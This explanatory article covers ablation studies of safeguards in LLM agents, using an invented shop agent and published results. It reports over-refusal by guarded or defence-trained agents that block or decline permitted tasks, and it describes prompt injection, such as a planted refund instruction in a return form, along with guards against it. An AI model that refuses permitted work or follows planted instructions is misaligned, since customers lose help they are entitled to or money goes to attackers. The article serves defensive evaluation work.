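# Ablation studies of safeguards in LLM agents: how to design them and how to read mixed results

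## What an ablation study of agent safeguards measures

In an ablation study, researchers remove, disable or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. They estimate the part's contribution from the difference between the intact and altered systems. Machine-learning researchers have mostly run such studies on the inner parts of neural networks, but the same method works on the safeguards that developers build around AI agents. Researchers switch a safeguard off, run the agent on the same tasks, and measure what gets worse and what gets better.

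### Agents, harnesses and safeguards

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a task. Consider an invented online shop with a customer-service agent. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The model reads the message, calls a tool that looks up the order, reads the result, calls another tool that pays 30 dollars back to the customer's card, and writes a reply. The model itself produces only text. The software that turns a piece of that text into a payment is the harness, which covers everything around the model that decides what it sees, which tools it can call and when it stops. (Some papers say scaffold.)

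Under the shop's rules, the agent may refund up to 100 dollars on its own, and anything larger needs a manager. It may send money only to a card in the customer's name, and it must keep home addresses private. The agent can break these rules by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make it act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, the notes field of a return form might contain a line asking for a 400 dollar refund to a stranger's card. The model receives the customer's request and the attacker's line as one run of text, and may follow the attacker's.

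A safeguard is a part of the agent system meant to prevent harmful, forbidden or mistaken actions. The shop could install several:

- An input filter scans the return form before the model reads it and removes text that looks like a planted instruction.
- An instruction in the prompt states the refund limit and tells the model to treat forms as information only.
- A permission check is ordinary code between the model and the payment tool, and it blocks any refund that breaks a fixed rule.
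- A reviewer model, which is a second language model, reads each proposed action and judges whether it fits what the customer asked for.
- Human approval holds the action until an employee confirms it.

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences against prompt injection into detection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checking and policy enforcement. It also records whether each defence intervenes before the model reads outside data, while the model processes the data, or after it has proposed an action. Fine-tuning, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, is hard to ablate because an experimenter cannot switch it off in a finished model. Its effect is therefore counted as part of the model's own behaviour. System design is also hard to ablate because it rebuilds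 the whole agent around the defence, leaving no separate part to remove.

### Where the method comes from

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away", and the practice began with living tissue. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) traces the technique back more than two hundred years. The AI pioneer Allen Newell applied the term to technical systems in a tutorial on speech recognition that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had designed every component of those systems, but nobody could tell how much each one contributed to overall performance.

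Newell added the condition that the system must still run, even if less well, when a part is missing. It is easy to break this condition unknowingly when removing safeguards. Suppose the shop's payment tool accepts calls only from the permission check. An engineer who deletes the check also stops the agent from making payments. No refunds go out, even to attackers, so removing the safeguard appears to have made the agent safer. A fair test needs an agent that can still make payments, such as one whose check approves every call. "Removing" a safeguard can therefore mean deleting it or keeping it in place but having it approve everything.

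According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), researchers often run ablation studies after the fact to justify a design choice by showing that a new module brings a measurable benefit, rather than to learn how the system works. A team that has already shipped a reviewer model has a strong incentive to do the same. The habit is riskier with safeguards because they can improve one metric while worsening another, and a team that looks only at the metric it hoped to improve will miss the loss.

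### The metrics, worked out on ten tasks

Suppose the shop runs its agent on ten tasks, once without the permission check and once with it. Each configuration being compared is called an arm, and each run of the agent on one task is called an episode. A tester has planted an injection in each of tasks 6 to 10. All figures are invented.

| Task | Without the check | With the check | Seconds, without / with |
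|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund 30 dollars for a broken mug | Agent pays | Agent pays | 10 / 10 |
| 2. Refund 45 dollars to the customer's replacement card | Agent pays | Check blocks the payment; customer gets nothing | 12 / 20 |
| 3. Refund 180 dollars, which needs a manager | Agent pays without asking | Check blocks the payment; agent passes the case to a manager | 10 / 18 |
| 4. Say where a parcel is | Agent answers | Agent answers | 6 / 6 |
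| 5. Refund 20 dollars for a late delivery | Agent pays | Agent pays | 12 / 12 |
| 6. Refund 25 dollars; planted text asks for 90 dollars to a stranger's card | Agent pays both | Agent pays the customer; check blocks the other payment | 14 / 18 |
| 7. Say where a parcel is; planted text asks for 400 dollars to a stranger's card | Agent pays the stranger and never answers | Check blocks the payment; agent answers | 10 / 20 |
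| 8. Refund 60 dollars; planted text asks for the customer's home address | Agent pays the customer and sends the address | Agent pays the customer and sends the address | 12 / 12 |
| 9. Refund 15 dollars; planted text asks for 90 dollars to a stranger's card | Agent pays the customer only | Agent pays the customer only | 8 / 8 |
| 10. Change a delivery date; planted text asks for 90 dollars to a stranger's card | Agent stops and does nothing | Agent stops and does nothing | 6 / 6 |

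The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Without the check, three of the five attempts succeed (tasks 6, 7 and 8), so the rate is 60%. With the check, the rate is 20%. Only task 8 succeeds, because the check inspects payments and not outgoing messages.

The violation rate is the share of all episodes in which the agent takes a forbidden action, whether or not anyone attacked it. Without the check, the agent breaks a rule in tasks 3, 6, 7 and 8, which is 40% of the ten episodes. With the check, it breaks a rule only in task 8, or 10%. This metric should be kept separate from attack success because the agent can break a rule without being tricked, as it did when it paid 180 dollars in task 3.

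Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, here tasks 1 to 5. Without the check, the agent completes four and fails task 3, where it should have fetched a manager. With the check, it also completes four but fails task 2, because the shop's rules allow a replacement card and the check accepts only the card on the original order. Benign utility is 80% in both arms, but the failure affects a different customer in each.

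Over-refusal means declining or failing to do something that is permitted and was asked for, as happened in task 2. The agent could properly grant four of the ordinary requests by itself (tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5). It met all four without the check and three with it, so over-refusal rises from 0% to 25%. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the document of test results published with its models), Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts. That definition suits a chatbot, but evaluating an agent requires the wider one, because in task 2 the model did try to pay and the harness stopped it.

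Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks still completed correctly while an attack is present. The customer gets what was asked for in tasks 6, 8 and 9 (60%) without the check, and in tasks 6 to 9 (80%) with it. Task 6 counts as completed even in the arm where the stranger also got 90 dollars. A stricter count that also requires the attack to fail gives 20% without the check and 60% with it. Experimenters need to say which count they use.

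The last measurements are cost and delay. The ten episodes take 100 seconds without the check and 130 with it, so the average rises from 10 seconds per episode to 13. The check's code runs almost instantly; the extra time comes from the model generating its next step after a blocked call. If the model fees for the ten episodes rose from 30 cents to 36, the cost per episode would rise from 3 cents to 3.6. Ji and colleagues measure this overhead in elapsed time and in tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. They complain that most work on defences focuses on task success and neglects overhead and false alarms on harmless requests.

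An effect is the difference between two arms on one metric. For rates, the unit is the percentage point.

| Metric | Without the check | With the check | Effect of adding the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Violation rate | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| Benign utility | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 25% | +25 points |
| Utility under attack | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
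| Delay per episode | 10 s | 13 s | +3 s |
| Cost per episode | 3.0 cents | 3.6 cents | +0.6 cents |

Percentage points and percentages are easy to mix up. A fall from 60% to 20% is a fall of 40 points, or two thirds, so a developer who writes "reduced attacks by 67%" makes the same result look larger. A relative figure also doesn't show the starting rate, since a fall from 0.6% to 0.2% is two thirds as well. Ten tasks are far too few for a real decision, because a single episode can change the attack success rate by 20 points.

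### The bare model, the whole system and the single safeguard

Someone testing an agent may want to know how the bare model behaves, how the whole system behaves, or what one safeguard adds. Each question requires a different experiment, and people regularly mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

A test run only with the safeguards switched off measures the model and whatever basic harness it needs to act. Many published safety figures come from such tests. Anthropic (2026) states in its summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, that its agent tests leave out the extra safeguards in its products unless noted. On one prompt-injection benchmark, an attacker had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 83.2% for the previous Haiku. This is strong evidence that the newer model resists prompt injection better, but it doesn't show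 how often attacks succeed in a finished product or help a developer decide whether to pay for an input filter.

A tester can learn how the whole system behaves from a single arm that runs it as customers will use it. Measuring what one safeguard adds requires two arms that differ only in that safeguard.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains a simple real example with two arms. The company placed the model in 129 browser environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. It chose environments where the agent was certain to see the attack, allowed ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the injection had worked. One arm ran without safeguards. The other ran with "auto mode", which combines probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.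 With extended thinking on, the attack success rate was 3.70% without safeguards and 0% with auto mode, an effect of −3.7 points. For the older Claude Opus 4.8 the rates were 31.5% and 0.08%, an effect of about −31 points, and for Claude Sonnet 5 they were 0.93% and 0%. The same safeguard reduced the attack success rate by more than thirty times as many points on Opus 4.8 as on Sonnet 5, mainly because a safeguard cannot stop attacks that were already failing.

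Comparing these two arms measures the combined effect of auto mode's probes and classifier, not how much each contributes. Anthropic tested the probes alone in coding environments, where they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. But those tests used different tasks and a different attacker, so subtracting one effect from the other would not isolate the classifier's effect. The two-arm comparison also covers only attack success. A buyer would also want to know how many ordinary browser tasks auto mode interrupts.

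Attack success can itself be measured in more than one way. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. When it added the probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The safeguard therefore appears slightly better against a random attempt but slightly worse against an attacker who can try 200 times. Differences this small may also be chance. In a computer-use test, the rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic enabled the probes. That is one more success in 2,800 attempts, and the company describes the difference as indistinguishable from noise.

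News coverage of the browser result conflated the model with the system. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero under a headline that named only the model, but that result came from the model with auto mode on. Without safeguards, the model let through 3.70% of attempts. Treating 3.70% as the product's rate would be the opposite mistake. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork, the product in which it ran the browser test, never operates without safeguards, so no customer uses the configuration that produced that figure.

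Rankings across companies can also mix a model's own robustness with the effect of its safeguards. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a 2.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 16.5% for the best rival, Muse Spark. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested rivals through their public endpoints, which may include some. If they do, the ranking compares Anthropic's models alone with rival models plus safeguards, and the gap between the models themselves could be larger than reported.

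### How much the harness alone can change

Safeguards are one group of design choices outside the model, and other choices in the harness can change results just as much. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to safety in which an agent has to work out unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, gave the same model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026.

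The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. The higher one came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense long conversations. The 37-point gap does not fully isolate the harness's effect, because the two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. At maximum effort the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 36 points; at high effort they are 54.8% and 99.9%, a difference of 45. At low effort the difference is 80 points. Scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, while those in the Provider Adapter hardly changed.

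OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of cutting them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, so its advice that others test with these settings is not neutral. But ARC Prize's own runs confirm the size of the effect, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with each condition labelled.

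Comparing scores from different harnesses produces large errors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch was its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of 92 points. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap was 55 points.

The same mistake can occur on a smaller scale in a careless study of safeguards. Suppose the shop adds a reviewer model whose comments go into the agent's conversation, and the harness drops the oldest messages when the conversation grows too long. The arm with the reviewer will lose the customer's first message sooner. If benign utility then falls by five points, the loss may come partly from the reviewer's judgements and partly from the missing message, and comparing only these two arms cannot separate the two effects.

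## Which metrics a safeguard should be expected to improve

Nobody should expect a safeguard to improve every metric by default. A safeguard acts at one point in the agent's run, and it can move only the metrics that depend on what happens there. The shop's permission check, for instance, could do nothing about the leaked home address. When a developer adds one safeguard to an agent that already works, these are reasonable starting expectations, which an experimenter still has to turn into testable hypotheses:

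| Safeguard added | Attack success | Violations | Benign utility | Over-refusal | Utility under attack | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that aborts the task | Falls | Fall | Level or falls | Rises | Level or falls | Extra check per step, but some episodes end early |
| Guard that blocks one action and returns a reason | Falls | Fall | Level or falls slightly | Rises slightly | Rises | Rise |
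| Rule-based permission check | Falls for attacks that break a coded rule | Coded ones fall to zero | Level or rises | Rises if the code is stricter than the policy | Rises | Nearly level, apart from retries |
| Instruction in the prompt | Falls partly | Fall partly | Level | Level or rises | Rises partly | Nearly level |
| Safety training of the model | Falls | Uncertain | Level or falls | Level or rises | Uncertain | Level per step, but rise if the agent gets stuck |
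| Check for the agent's own mistakes | Level | Fall where a mistake would break a rule | Rises | Level | Rises slightly | Could go either way |

### Guards that abort the task

An aborting guard ends the episode as soon as it flags something. Attack success should fall, and so should violations if the guard looks for them. Aborting can never complete a task, so benign utility and utility under attack can only stay level or fall, apart from chance. For example, if a customer's return form contains planted text, the abort blocks the customer's legitimate refund along with the attacker's.

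*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this prediction. It ran agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B through three kinds of prompt-injection test, both unguarded and guarded by LlamaFirewall, an open-source system that aborts when it detects an attack. LlamaFirewall was run with two different detector models. In all twelve comparisons, the guarded agent's utility under attack was lower than the unguarded agent's, by 1 to 15 points.

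A guard does damage on ordinary tasks when it raises a false alarm by flagging a harmless step. If it wrongly stops a share *p* of steps, independently at each step, it leaves a share (1 − *p*)^*n* of benign *n*-step tasks unstopped. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it leaves about 90% of 10-step tasks unstopped, 74% of 30-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To leave 95% of 30-step tasks unstopped, it could raise no more than about one false alarm in 600 steps.

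In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. If the guard wrongly flags only one unusual kind of payment, its errors are concentrated in a few tasks and the formula overstates the loss. The formula still explains why a guard can seem harmless in a test of short tasks but cause long ones to fail.

Many guards also flag far more than 1% of safe calls. Mou and colleagues tested several on 1,220 recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The accuracy and recall they report imply that their own guard, TS-Guard, flagged about 7% of the safe calls, ShieldAgent-THU about 54%, and GPT-4o used as a guard about 62%. Planted instructions in the recorded history make harmless calls look suspicious, so these rates should be lower on tasks without them.

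Attack success rate does not show any of this. Suppose the shop replaces its agent with an automatic reply asking every customer to try again tomorrow. On the ten tasks, attack success and violations both fall to 0%, compared with 20% and 10% under the permission check, so a developer who looked only at attack success would choose the automatic reply. But benign utility and utility under attack are also 0%, and over-refusal is 100%.

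### Guards that block one action and return a reason

A guard can instead block the suspicious action, tell the agent why, and let it carry on. Attack success should fall about as far as with an abort, but utility under attack can now rise, because an agent that the attacker would have diverted can return to the user's task. False alarms also ruin fewer tasks. If the agent recovers from nine in ten of them, a 1% per-step false-alarm rate leaves about 97% of 30-step tasks intact instead of 74%.

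Mou and colleagues compared aborting with returning feedback. For the GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Arm | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| TS-Guard, abort | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| TS-Guard, return feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, return feedback | 1.35% | 24.86% |

Returning feedback let through slightly more attacks than aborting did, but the agent completed about twice as many of the users' tasks. Some of the 22-point gap may come from an input filter that only the aborting arm had. In the last row, feedback from ShieldAgent-THU, which raises far more false alarms, left the agent completing fewer tasks than it did with no guard. This happened in all six combinations of agent and test.

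A cleaner comparison varied only what the agent was told. With the Qwen agent and injections hidden in tool results, attack success was 86.5% without a guard, 26.04% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.00% when it also received the guard's analysis. Utility under attack was 52.25%, 52.45% and 58.12%, respectively. The rating alone accounted for most of the drop in attack success, but performance on users' tasks improved noticeably only when the agent also received the analysis.

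In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TRIAD, a framework whose guard, Tri-Guard, can let an action proceed, refuse the task, or send the plan back with instructions to drop the harmful part and keep the rest. They tested it on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. When the attacker's instructions were placed in tool results, average attack success across four agents fell from 68.95% to 7.80%, and average completion of the users' tasks rose from 41.53% to 72.68%.

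They also put TS-Guard into the same framework. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent and TS-Guard as the safeguard, 4.24% of attacks succeeded, but the agent refused 94.63% of the time and completed 0.59% of the users' tasks. With Tri-Guard, 6.05% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 61.59% of the tasks. Sun and colleagues rightly conclude that a low attack success rate is not enough to judge a guard's quality.

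The two studies report conflicting results for ToolSafe. When Sun and colleagues reran the original ToolSafe framework under the same kind of attack, completion of users' tasks rose from 1.57% to 15.96% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 57.72% to 10.05% for Kimi-2.5 and from 36.39% to 10.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents and the exact tasks differed from those in the first study, and each team compared its own system with a rival's. The direction of the effect makes sense, but a developer would need to test the guard on their own agent before counting on gains as large as either team reported.

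### Permission checks and instructions in the prompt

A permission check also blocks an action and gives a reason, but ordinary code makes the decision. It should reduce violations of the rules it encodes to zero and have no effect on other violations. Over-refusal rises wherever the code is stricter than the policy, as with the shop's replacement card. Benign utility can rise too, because an agent that was about to break a rule by mistake can try again.

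*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on an airline's customer-service agent (50 tasks), an in-car assistant (100 tasks) and a medical-records assistant (300 tasks). Every arm had the full policy in its prompt, so the study measures what enforcement in code adds to written instructions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the checks had no effect.

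| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, without / with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% / 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% / 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% / 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% / 67% | below 0.01 |

With the checks on, violations of the coded rules were 0% by design, because the code rejects every call that breaks one. The measured result is task completion, which rose in all four rows, though the two airline results could easily be chance. The GPT-5 airline gain was one task out of 50. The medical result also depends on the baseline. Compared with a third arm, in which the agent wrote its own web requests instead of using eight ready-made tools, the checks raised completion only from 64% to 67% (p = 0.27).

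Hong and colleagues read through the runs and suggest that the improvement comes from the error messages. A blocked call returns a message naming the broken rule, and the agent often uses it to find a permitted way to finish. This is plausible, but some guarded tools in the airline and medical tests also required extra information that the unguarded versions did not, such as the customer's identity before a cancellation. This requirement may itself have made the agent more careful. The in-car tools had no such additions, so the improvement there is easier to attribute to the checks.

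In the same study, agents with the rules in their prompts still broke at least one rule in 20% to 52% of ordinary tasks, and in up to 78% of medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate them. An instruction in the prompt should therefore reduce successful attacks and violations without eliminating them. Because it blocks nothing by itself, benign utility should stay about the same unless the model becomes overcautious.

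*SAFEHARNESS* (2026) reports results that fit this expectation. Lin, Liu and colleagues added a safety policy to the prompt of two versions of a DeepSeek model, each in three harnesses. Attack success fell by 8 to 14 percentage points in all six cases. In the simplest harness with the non-reasoning version, for example, it fell from 49.2% to 38.7%. Task completion changed by less than 1.5 points in five cases and rose by about 5 in the sixth. But the completion metric counts any meaningful response, so it could miss a loss of quality.

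### Safety training of the model

Training the model to resist attacks affects the agent at every step, including steps with no attack. It should lower attack success without adding a separate check to run, but it is more likely to reduce benign utility than a filter that does nothing on clean tasks. If training makes the agent worse at using tools, it also makes the agent worse at carrying out an attacker's request, so this damage can look like protection when the experimenter reports only attack success.

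Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, argue that this damage is severe. They tested small open models on 97 AgentDojo tasks with a limit of ten steps, and sometimes added harmless phrases that resembled attacks to the tool results. Their abstract reports that defence-trained models timed out on 99% of tasks, against 13% for undefended ones. Those two figures come from different base models. Within each base model, the timeouts were:

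| Base model | Undefended | StruQ training | SecAlign training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.4% | 19.6% | 36.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 85.6% | 99.0% |

The matched effect of SecAlign is thus 23 points on Llama and 50 on Mistral. Both are large, but neither is the 86 points that the abstract suggests. A later version made by Meta timed out on only 14.4% of tasks, so defence training doesn't have to break an agent. (Its nearest comparison is the 13.4% for Llama-3-8B, although Meta trained it from the newer Llama-3.1-8B.)

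Tool calls in a format that the harness couldn't read can't be the main reason the SecAlign models failed. On the first step, these models produced no malformed output but refused to act on about 47% of benign tasks, before they had seen any outside data. The cause is less clear for StruQ, which trains models to expect special tags around instructions and data. About 70% of its first actions were malformed. Li and Zhao report that their harness removed the tags and that they found deeper faults when they inspected the output by hand, but they give no counts. The Llama model with StruQ completed 80.4% of tasks despite getting only 22.7% of its first actions right, so many of those faults can't have been serious.

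The completion figures are somewhat suspect because completions and timeouts add up to exactly 100% in every configuration. If a completion means a correct answer, then no run ended with a wrong one, which would be remarkable for models this small. The metric may instead count every run that ended on its own. The paper's claim that training also weakened security rests on a test with 289 attack prompts. Li and Zhao selected 160 of them because a base model had refused them and a defended model had complied, so the test can reveal how defences fail but not how often they do.

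### Checks that catch the agent's own mistakes

Some checks protect the agent from its own errors rather than from attackers, and these should mainly raise benign utility. Attack success should stay level, because a payment to an attacker can be well formed and pass the check. Each check takes a little time, but catching an error early can save many steps, so total running time may rise or fall.

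*SWE-agent* (2024), an early example, describes a system that lets a language model find and fix faults in software. In its ablation, a syntax check on the agent's edits raised the share of tasks solved. Without this check, an agent can save a broken edit and spend its next steps on errors it introduced itself. The permission checks on medical records similarly helped in ordinary use. Without them, the agent broke a rule in 23% of the 300 ordinary tasks, even though nobody was trying to make it misbehave.

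### Whether safety has to cost utility

Some trade-off is probably unavoidable, because a guard that can't identify attacks with certainty will miss some and block some harmless actions. Making it stricter stops more attacks but also more harmless actions. If the agent would have completed the task properly anyway, the guard can't improve the result and may make it worse.

Several results fit this argument. *DreamGuard* (2026) compares seven guards on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. All seven raised the safety rate above its original 18.75% and lowered utility below its original 94.23%. The predictive guard in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) raised one model's safety adherence by 5.78 points and lowered its task completion by 4.66. Even Tri-Guard lost some safety as it became more helpful. Before its special training, the same model completed only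 26.53% of users' tasks but let through 5.40% of attacks, compared with 7.80% afterwards.

However, a safer guard does not always lose more benign cases. In the *DreamGuard* comparison, four guards lost only two of the 52 benign cases, and one of those four had the highest safety rate, 72.92%. Another guard lost 14 benign cases and reached a safety rate of only 41.67%. Adjusting the strictness of one guard involves a trade-off between safety and performance on benign cases, but switching to a better guard may improve both.

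In the cases where safety and utility both improved on the unguarded agent, that agent had also been failing in a way the safeguard could repair. Under attack, Qwen3-32B completed 1.57% of users' tasks without a guard, and Tri-Guard raised that by 60 points. GPT-5.1 already completed 70.42%, and the same guard added 2 points. The airline checks show a similar pattern. They added 12 points for GPT-4o, which often broke the rules, and 2 for GPT-5, which broke them less often. In the *DreamGuard* test, by contrast, the unguarded agent already handled 49 of 52 benign cases, so a guard could improve the result on at most three.

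The safeguard's response to an alarm also matters. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports a 22.3% loss of utility when a server rewrote the content, but no measurable loss of task completion from guards on the agent's actions. However, those action guards improved safety only modestly, raising the share of safe outcomes from 89.4% to 92.9%.

Some of the disagreement is about what "utility" means. Lin and colleagues tested a multi-agent harness and found that their full set of safeguards lowered task completion from 86.5% to 77.9% but raised utility under attack from 48.1% to 59.4%. Task completion includes unsafe completions, while utility under attack includes only attacked tasks that the agent completed safely. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in completion to blocked unsafe actions, but some of it could be over-refusal, and the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

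A guard against attacks should be expected to raise utility under attack and to lower benign utility slightly or not at all. It is reasonable to expect a gain in benign utility only if the unguarded agent already makes mistakes that the safeguard can catch and the agent can correct. Even a safeguard that improves every metric may, by chance, appear to worsen one of them in a small study.

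## Writing hypotheses that a mixed result can still test

A team testing a safeguard often starts with the hypothesis that "the safeguard improves performance". Whether this means improving at least one metric or all of them, the hypothesis doesn't help much when the results are mixed.

A hypothesis that passes if any one metric improves is almost impossible to refute. If a safeguard does nothing and the team measures seven independent metrics, each equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that at least one looks better is 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99%. Even if the team counts only improvements with a p-value below 0.05, the probability is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. Metrics from the same episodes are usually related, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a useless safeguard would still pass far too often.

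One exception refutes the hypothesis that a safeguard improves every metric. The shop's permission check lowers attack success by 40 points but fails this test because it adds three seconds per episode. Nearly every safeguard takes some time and would fail for the same reason. The failure also doesn't show which metric got worse, so a check that makes customers wait three seconds gets the same result as one that refuses a quarter of their valid requests.

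### The prediction table

A better hypothesis includes a separate prediction for each metric. Before the test, the team can write these predictions in a table with one row per safeguard and one column per metric. Each cell contains the direction and smallest effect that matters if the safeguard is meant to help, the largest loss the team will tolerate if it might do harm, or a prediction of no change if it has no way of affecting the outcome.

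Here is an invented table for four of the shop's safeguards, each added to an agent with none of the others. In a pilot of the unprotected agent, 40% of attacks on payments and 30% of attacks on home addresses succeeded. The agent broke a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, benign utility was 80%, and utility under attack was 50%. Changes are in percentage points unless marked as seconds.

| Safeguard added | Attacks on payments | Attacks on addresses | Violations on ordinary tasks | Benign utility | Over-refusal | Utility under attack | Delay |
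|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Fall by 15 or more | Fall by 15 or more | No change (±2) | Loss of 2 at most | Rise of 2 at most | Rises by 5 or more | Rise of 1 s at most |
| Instruction in the prompt | Fall by 10 or more | Fall by 10 or more | Fall by 3 or more | Loss of 2 at most | Rise of 2 at most | Rises by 5 or more | No change (±0.5 s) |
| Permission check | Fall by 30 or more | No change (±3) | Fall by 8 or more | Loss of 2 at most | Rise of 3 at most | Rises by 5 or more | Rise of 4 s at most |
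| Reviewer model | Fall by 20 or more | Fall by 20 or more | No change (±2) | Loss of 3 at most | Rise of 3 at most | Rises by 5 or more | Rise of 6 s at most |

The "no change" cells follow from how each safeguard works. The permission check does not cover addresses. The reviewer model checks only what the customer asked for, so it would approve a 180 dollar refund that needs a manager. These cells still need a range, because two runs of the same agent rarely produce identical rates. Showing that a change lies inside its range, or a loss within its limit, takes a separate statistical test, because failing to detect a loss doesn't prove there isn't one.

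The limits should come from what the shop stands to gain or lose. Suppose attackers plant payment instructions in 1,000 return forms a year, and each successful attack costs 90 dollars. An input filter that costs 13,500 dollars a year pays for itself if it prevents 150 successful attacks, so the smallest effect that matters is a drop of 15 percentage points in the attack success rate. If the shop handles 50,000 ordinary requests a year, a 2-point loss of benign utility means 1,000 more of them fail. The team has to decide whether it can accept that loss before it knows which safeguard the decision would favor.

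Suppose that with the permission check on, attacks on payments fall by 34 points, attacks on addresses fall by 12, and benign utility falls by 9. The payment prediction holds and the other two fail. The address result is the most informative because the check cannot have blocked those attacks, so something else about the agent must have changed. Perhaps the payment tool's new description, which lists all the rules, makes the model less likely to act at all.

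The team should also decide what it will conclude if a metric moves in the opposite direction from the one predicted. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a preregistered ablation study of attacks on agents' memory, set thresholds of 30 and 15 points for the increase in attack success when a component was removed. Those thresholds could not be used to interpret a decrease.

### Predictions that separate two explanations

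A safeguard can reduce violations by blocking specific forbidden actions or by making the agent passive, so that it does less of everything. Both explanations predict fewer violations, but only passivity predicts lower benign utility. A prediction that differs between two explanations is called a discriminating prediction.

To see how much such a prediction can show, the team can write down how likely each result would be under each explanation. These probabilities are invented:

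| Result | If the safeguard blocks specific actions | If it makes the agent passive | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations fall, utility holds | 0.60 | 0.05 | Blocking, 12 to 1 |
| Violations and utility both fall | 0.20 | 0.80 | Passivity, 4 to 1 |
| Violations do not fall | 0.20 | 0.15 | Blocking, 4 to 3 |

The ratio of the two probabilities in each row measures how strongly that result favours one explanation over the other. Suppose the team initially thought passivity three times as likely as blocking, so the odds of blocking to passivity were 1 to 3. If violations fell and utility held, the team would multiply those odds by 12, giving 4 to 1 in favour of blocking. If both fell, the odds would drop to 1 to 12.

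If the team measured only violations, it would learn almost nothing about which explanation is right, because the total probability that violations fall is 0.80 under blocking and 0.85 under passivity, a ratio close to 1.

The ratio of 12 to 1 depends heavily on the 0.05, which is a guess. If the benign tasks are so easy that even a passive agent has a 20% chance of keeping its utility level, the ratio drops to 3 to 1. A safeguard might also both block specific actions and make the agent more passive, in which case neither explanation is complete. So the team should look for other predictions that differ between the two explanations, starting with what they expect to find in the logs. If the safeguard blocks specific actions, the agent should attempt about as many payments as before, and the log should include forbidden payments that were stopped. A passive agent would attempt fewer payments,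 leaving fewer to stop.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) trained models to decline questions whose answers nobody can know. On a test containing only such questions, a model that has learned to tell them from answerable ones gets the same score as one that declines everything. The study therefore specified a matched set of answerable questions before running the evaluations.

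### Risky and elaborate predictions

Philosophers and statisticians have long argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the prediction could easily have failed. Karl Popper's favourite example was the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, Popper says the risk impressed him because the theory was incompatible with results that everyone before Einstein would have expected. He contrasted it with psychological theories that almost any human behaviour could be taken to confirm. The hypothesis that a safeguard improves some metric has the same weakness, since almost any mixed result would confirm it.

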